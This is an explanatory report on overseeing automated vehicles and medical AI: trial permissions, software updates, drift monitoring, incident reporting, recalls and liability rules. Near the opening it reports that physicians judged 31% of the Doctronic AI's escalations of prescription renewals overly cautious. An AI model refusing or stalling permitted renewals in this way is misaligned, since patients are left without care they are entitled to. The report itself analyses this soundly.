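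The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians who reviewed these clinical escalations considered 31% of them overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This could spare patients needless delays, but it could also let through more unsafe renewals. The tuned system would differ slightly from the one the physicians reviewed, so the state should ask for new evidence on the cases affected by the change.

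The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement too late and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it will no longer apply once the AI renews prescriptions without prior review. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

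After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic classed its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

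After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, so permission had not widened automatically with time. Healthesystems writes that in the next phase, physicians will review the renewals of all 1,000 patients afterwards, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports that they will review a 10% sample. If they found no errors, a full review would show that the error rate was probably below about 0.3%, but a sample of 100 would show only that it was probably below about 3%.

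The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with agreement rates and lets the state end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. If the state ended it, patients who rely on the service would need another way to renew their prescriptions. A patient with acne can usually wait a few weeks for an appointment, but one taking a drug for epilepsy or depression may not be able to. A state that wants to withdraw permission quickly should therefore require the company to arrange in advance for doctors to take over.

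### Vehicle exemptions with changing terms

NHTSA has adopted a similar approach for cars that do not meet all US safety standards, for example because they lack a brake pedal. Manufacturers can apply for a general exemption to sell such cars or use them commercially. In the past, the agency rarely attached conditions, and any it did attach stayed the same for the vehicle's whole life. NHTSA found this impractical for automated cars, which may start at low speed in a small area and later gain entirely different capabilities.

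Since June 2025, NHTSA has been able to divide an exemption into two parts. The published decision contains a permanent condition that places the vehicles under continuing oversight, and a separate operational authorisation sets the manufacturer's current terms. NHTSA can issue a new authorisation when the manufacturer asks for a change or a safety problem emerges.

Suppose the first authorisation allows a robotaxi without pedals to drive in one district, by day, at up to 25 miles per hour. After six months without a serious crash, the company asks to drive at night and at up to 45 miles per hour. The good record is relevant but not sufficient, because the car would have more than three times as much kinetic energy at 45 miles per hour as at 25, and its cameras would have to work in the dark. NHTSA could allow night driving at 25 miles per hour first. If crashes then increased, it would know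 to suspect the night driving rather than the higher speed.

The type of exemption a company holds limits what it may do. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, an exemption for demonstrations, the first it had given to an automated vehicle built in the United States. To run a paid service, a company needs a general exemption, whose terms can change.

Flexible terms let NHTSA respond to evidence faster than a fixed exemption would, but they also make it easier to widen permission without much scrutiny. NHTSA must invite public comments before it grants a general exemption, but its account of the new process describes no such step for later authorisations. That account also gives no numerical targets like Utah's. A later expansion to a whole city might therefore get no public debate, even if the small first deployment was debated thoroughly. NHTSA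 could reduce this problem by publishing each new authorisation with the evidence behind it.

### Approving software changes in advance

Regulators approve a particular version of a product, but AI providers want to keep improving their software. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. Hospitals would go on using software with known weaknesses if every retraining took months to approve, but the original approval would soon mean little if companies could make any change without review.

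In December 2022, Congress empowered the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers submit with their devices. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider set out at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

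For the breast-screening software, a plan might allow the provider to retrain the model on images from two more makes of scanner. It might require each new version to reach a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% on a fixed set of test images, with separate minimums for dense breast tissue. Different changes would then have different consequences:

| Change | Can the provider release it under the plan? |
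|---|---|
| A retrained version handles one of the new scanners and passes every test | Yes |
| A retrained version passes overall but misses more tumours in dense tissue than the plan allows | No, the provider has to improve it or keep the old version |
| The software starts to read scans of women who already have a lump | No, this is a new use |
| The software clears low-risk scans without a radiologist | No, this turns decision support into autonomous medical AI |

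The last change could involve perhaps a single setting and still remove the person on whom the safety argument depended, while retraining could alter millions of numbers inside the model without changing how it is used. The size of a change to the code is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a new review.

A badly designed plan could let quality slip over successive updates. If each version may be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare each version with the one the FDA originally authorised. Repeated testing could also let an inadequate version pass by luck. If each inadequate version has an independent 5% chance of passing, a provider that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping some test images in reserve for the final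 candidate reduces this risk.

The provider should also tell the hospital when the software changes, and tell its radiologists what has changed. A radiologist who has learned that the old version is weak on dense tissue may keep double-checking those scans while the new version makes mistakes on other scans.

### Updates sent to cars

Over-the-air software updates to cars create the same problem as retraining a medical model. An update that improves how a car merges could make it worse at detecting cyclists. US manufacturers do not need approval for each update. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing software updates, and to go back to the approval authority if an update affects the characteristics that the authority approved.

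Crash statistics are a slow way to tell whether an update has made a fleet less safe. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 17 million a month, and have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 11 to 12 in a typical month. If an update doubled the rate, the rise to about 23 would probably stand out within a month. A 20% increase, to about 14, would look like ordinary variation. Crashes that cause serious injury or death happen about once in 90 million miles, so even a doubling could go unnoticed for a year.

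Sending the update to a tenth of the fleet first would expose fewer people to a fault, but that tenth would have only about one injury crash a month. The company would therefore have to judge the update by more frequent events, such as hard braking and late detections, and by replaying recorded journeys with the new software. It also needs a quick way to restore the old version. A slow rollout of an urgent repair may be dangerous, since most of the fleet keeps the known fault in the meantime.

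### Performance drift

Software can become less accurate even if nobody updates it. Performance drift is a change in how well a system works, caused by changes in its surroundings since its developers trained and tested it. For example, a hospital might buy new scanners, begin to serve older patients or change how its nurses record symptoms. The relationship between a clinical sign and a disease can also change.

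In April 2020, for example, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model, as *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes. The pandemic had changed which patients came to the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean, and the model was raising false alerts. Clinicians' complaints helped the hospital notice the problem, but a model that silently missed cases would not prompt such complaints.

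Hospitals can look for drift in the software's inputs, such as patients' ages and the makes of scanner; in its outputs, such as the share of scans it flags; and in patients' true diagnoses. The inputs and outputs are available immediately, but the true diagnoses, which matter most, come later.

Suppose a screening programme examines 2,500 women a week and the software normally flags 6% of them, or 150. Chance alone would make this number vary with a standard deviation of about 12. The hospital might investigate whenever the weekly count falls below 114 or rises above 186, three standard deviations either way. If a new scanner doubled the flags to 300, the count would pass the upper limit in the first week. The hospital would then have to find out why, because a rise in flags could also mean that more women with symptoms were attending.

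A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. Suppose about 8 in every 1,000 women have a cancer that the programme will eventually learn about, roughly the figure in the MASAI trial. That makes 20 cancers a week in a programme of this size. The hospital would need about 137 cancers, or seven weeks of screening, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. It would also have to wait for the missed cancers to be found, which can take two years. By then, the software would have missed about 200 extra cancers.

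The hospital can shorten the delay by running a small set of archived scans with known results through the software every month. It can then detect an unannounced change in the software at the next run. Archived scans cannot reveal drift caused by new scanners or new patients, so the hospital also needs to send a random sample of recent scans to radiologists who have not seen the software's results.

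### Reporting crashes and missed diagnoses

Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a level 2 system. Before then, the agency learned of such crashes by chance, for example from the news or the police. From June to December 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

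The order therefore leads to action, but the figures do not show which system is safer. NHTSA does not divide the investigations and recalls between ADS and level 2, and the crash counts come without mileage. Many of the crashes may also have been another driver's fault. In June 2025, the agency stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that had seldom led to further action, as well as monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. This saves work for the agency and the companies, though minor crashes can sometimes reveal a pattern before a serious one happens. The UN rules require broader reporting, which also covers safety-relevant events that end without a crash.

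The United States also has a reporting system for medical devices, but AI errors are harder to recognise. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, while individual doctors may report voluntarily. These rules work best when somebody can see that the device failed. A robotaxi's collision leaves visible damage and a recording, but if scan-reading software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees, the hospital may record a missed diagnosis rather than a device failure. Months may pass before anybody finds the cancer, and the software may have worked as designed.

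*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's database of these reports and found fewer than 1,000 for more than 800 AI devices over more than a decade, most of them from a handful of products. It is unlikely that nearly all the other devices worked without a problem. The paper concludes that the reporting system is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices, partly because its categories were designed for physical products and fit problems such as drift poorly.

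*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation.

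The early recalls suggest that better testing before release would have caught some of the faults. But recalls are an imperfect measure of quality, because a company that monitors its product carefully may recall it more often than one that doesn't, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device. The finding on clinical validation is a correlation, so it does not prove that a trial would have prevented any particular recall. Regulators should examine a widely used device with no reports as closely as one with several.

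### Did the school-bus fix work?

The violations behind Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 had not caused crashes, so the crash-reporting order would not have revealed them. Much of the evidence came from the school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras. The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, and said five happened after Waymo had sent out updates to fix the problem.

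A recall of this kind doesn't take the cars off the road. Waymo owns its fleet and can update every car's software within days. In an ordinary recall, regulators track how many owners bring their cars in for repair. For a robotaxi fleet, that figure quickly reaches 100%, and it is harder to tell whether the repair works.

The Austin violation of January 2026 is only weak evidence against the new software, because the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* that in November, 11 months after the recall, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall was effective.

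To judge whether the fix worked, investigators need to know how often Waymo's cars meet a loading school bus. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 of 2,000 such buses before the update and 5 of 500 afterwards. The number of violations would have fallen by three quarters, but the rate would still be 1%. The count also falls when schools close, so a drop in July wouldn't show that the update worked. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below 0.1%, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or about 4,700 with one.

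Waymo could supply the number of encounters from its cars' recordings, and school bus cameras could provide an independent check. Investigators should also keep separate counts of cars that failed to stop, cars that stopped and then moved off by themselves, and cars that a remote agent cleared to proceed. Each group needs a different fix, and a single total could hide an increase in one group.

In June 2026, another recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Both recalls concern temporary signals that override a road's usual rules (a stop arm on a bus and a barrier across a ramp). Their technical causes may be quite different, but NHTSA could reasonably ask Waymo to test how its cars respond to other temporary signals, such as a police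 officer's hand gestures, before they lead to a third recall. Until Waymo has shown that a repair works, it can also narrow the cars' operational design domain, for instance by keeping them away from roads with planned closures or from school streets at drop-off time.

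## Who is liable when a human was meant to be in control

Recalls and permit decisions protect future passengers and patients, but people already hurt need to know who will compensate them, and prosecutors have to decide whether anybody committed an offence. Naming a human controller in advance suggests an answer to both questions, because a driver who must supervise or a radiologist who signs the report has a duty that a lawyer can cite when something goes wrong. Holding that person liable can be unfair if they had little ability to prevent the harm.

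### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the whole system fails, the public blames the nearest person, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but not yet on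 this plane. News reports mostly blamed the pilots.

Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then fails, the failure can only be the pilot's. The user of a level 3 car could be blamed in the same way if the car hands over control as its approval requires.

Her argument does not fit every accident. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software, not the technicians, who had no way of knowing about the fault. Her evidence is also limited to public perceptions of blame in a few well-known accidents, not court decisions. The Tempe prosecution of Uber's operator fits her argument, but one case cannot show how often courts blame the wrong person.

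The opposing view is that a named person takes more care because she will have to answer for mistakes, and that victims can hold someone accountable without having to work out which of many engineers was at fault. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

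Little direct evidence shows that naming one person as responsible improves care with AI, and the threat of liability can only affect what that person controls. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial they signed. A threat of punishment might make a driver put down her phone, but it cannot give her more time to take over. It is therefore fair to judge a liability rule by whether it makes those who could have prevented the harm pay for it.

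### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, for a person who sits where they could control an authorised car while it drives itself. The role resembles that of the fallback user at level 3.

The user-in-charge does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. This immunity can continue after the car hands control back to the user. If the car enters a junction too fast and then returns control, the user is protected unless her own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence.

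She remains responsible for being fit to drive, for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves the car. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

The most important exception is that the immunity normally ends once the car has asked the user to take control and the transition period has passed. Liability therefore depends on the length of that period. If it were ten seconds, a user who needed twelve to understand the traffic could be liable for a collision in the eleventh. The immunity still applies, however, if the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.

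A user who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The proof would usually be in the car's data, so the immunity protects her much less if she cannot get the data from the company.

Each authorised car must have a company that answers for how it drives. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau describes this company as primarily responsible for the offences from which the user is immune. However, the Act enforces the company's duties mainly through regulatory sanctions, such as fines and suspension. A car that needs no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator. Under a separate 2018 Act, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

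The immunity does not yet protect anybody, because the system for authorising cars has not started. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, and from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a car to UK customers as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. The marketing rule should mean that fewer drivers take their eyes off the road because an advertisement misled them.

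### Traffic violations without a driver

A robotaxi has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must report it to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), according to *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (FOX 11 Los Angeles). The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

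If the school-bus violation in Austin had happened in California, the notice would have gone to Waymo, not to the remote agent who wrongly answered "No". That would be right, because Waymo wrote the ambiguous question and let a single answer release the car. One notice may matter little to a company with thousands of cars, but 40 in a month for the same kind of turn would give the DMV good reason to demand a repair. The notices do not compensate anybody, so an injured person still has to claim damages.

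### Benavides v. Tesla

Carmakers have long relied on the argument that the driver of a level 2 car is to blame for a crash. A Florida jury accepted that argument only in part.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

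In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. The jury set total compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash.

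The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three safeguards: a geographical limit to stop Autopilot from working on that road, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these was customary in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. The brief adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

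The point about the accelerator is a strong argument against the demand for automatic braking but a weaker one against a geographical limit, because a driver who has to steer without help is less likely to search the floor for a phone. Whether a camera would have helped depends on how long McGee was looking away. Even the current UN rules allow five seconds before the first warning, and at 62 miles per hour the car would have travelled 139 metres in that time.

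The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such systems died in committee in March 2026.

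McGee was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because he could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Tesla could foresee that some drivers would look away, and it chose where Autopilot would work and how the car would monitor drivers' attention. Dividing the fault between McGee and Tesla is therefore more reasonable than blaming either alone, even if an appeal court finds the punitive damages excessive.

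### The doctor's bind

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice normally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough, since competent doctors also make mistakes.

AI advice creates two ways for a doctor to be blamed:

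| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | The patient gets the right care | The doctor ignored a correct warning |
| The AI is wrong | The doctor trusted a machine too much | The patient gets the right care |

Courts see only the cases that ended in harm, and whether the physician followed an AI's wrong advice or rejected its right advice, the other choice looks obvious afterwards. Chanda and colleagues' experiment, in which physicians accepted most of an AI's wrong answers and rejected a tenth of its right ones, suggests that both mistakes are common. The standard of care can also change as more doctors use a system, so that following its unusual advice may look reckless at first but ignoring it may look careless once most doctors use the system.

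### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in all five versions of the case, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants were told the AI's error rates.

AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% of study participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality the AI caught could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. Penn State reports that participants were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, or when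 they knew the AI's error rates.

Error rates matter to a jury because most flags in screening are false. Suppose software flags 60 of 1,000 mammograms, and 5 of those 60 women have cancer. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right, but a juror who hears about only one flag would not know that. If jurors hold radiologists liable whenever a dismissed flag turns out to be cancer, radiologists have a reason to recall nearly all 60 women.

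The team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, presented a similar case to 282 participants. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference is about 11 to 33 points.

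The second review did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. A hospital could require second looks to reduce its legal risk without finding any more tumours. At one minute each, second looks at 500 scans a day would take more than eight hours of radiologists' time, which might do more good if spent on doubtful cases. The participants read only short summaries, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court.

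### When no doctor decides

When autonomous medical AI makes a wrong decision, there is no individual doctor to blame. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of such systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal software IDx-DR, has done both. Doctronic has also taken out malpractice insurance for its AI that renews prescriptions in Utah.

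This arrangement gives the maker a direct reason to reduce errors. If one test in 20,000 led to a harmful mistake and the average claim cost $400,000, liability would cost the maker $20 a test, and halving the errors would save it $10 a test. The maker's promise would not normally cover a clinic that used the software on the wrong patients or failed to refer a patient it had flagged. A voluntary promise is also worth little if the company goes bankrupt or lets its insurance lapse, so regulators could reasonably make insurance a condition of approval.

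### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. Under both, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The 1985 rules left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive it is one, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, according to the recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A patient could therefore sue the provider of screening software that a hospital uses by subscription. The directive also removes the €500 minimum for claims and the option of capping a manufacturer's total liability. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product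 outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. This could include a hospital that retrains a model by itself.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the software's test results on dense breast tissue. The Benavides case shows why this matters. Tesla denied having certain crash data until an outside researcher retrieved it, and the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, Electrek reports.

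Courts will presume that a product is defective in three situations, which Chambers and Partners lists:

- the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that type of harm;
- the damage results from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

Courts can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

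A robotaxi that drove into a parked fire engine on a clear day would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but a missed tumour would not, because even good software misses some tumours. A patient whose tumour was missed would have to rely on the other presumptions. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act might count as mandatory safety requirements, but they will not apply to medical software until August 2028. Disclosure helps only if the software's logs still exist.

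Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm. If defective software and a careless radiologist both contributed to a missed cancer, the patient can claim the full loss from the software's manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital. Under such a rule, the Florida victims could have claimed all $129 million in compensatory damages from Tesla. Because the rule reduces what a company gains by blaming the human, it is the directive's most direct answer to Elish's concern.

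### Who could have prevented the harm?

The arrangements differ in how well they match liability to control:

| Arrangement | Who answers | Could they have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| UK user-in-charge | The company, until the transition period ends | Yes, but afterwards the user can only if the period was long enough |
| California notices | The manufacturer | Yes |
| Benavides verdict | The driver and Tesla | Yes, in different ways |
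| Malpractice claim over AI advice | The doctor, and often the hospital | The doctor can only with enough time and information |
| Insured autonomous AI | The maker | Yes for software errors, no for the clinic's mistakes |
| EU directive | The manufacturer | Yes for defects, no for overworked staff |

These arrangements most easily miss hospital managers, who decide how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. The product rules do not cover staffing, and a malpractice claim starts with the radiologist's own conduct. Employers often have to pay for their staff's negligence, which gives hospitals some reason to allow more time per scan. In many countries, a patient can also sue the hospital for organising the work badly, but would need records of how long radiologists had for each scan and how often they overruled the software.
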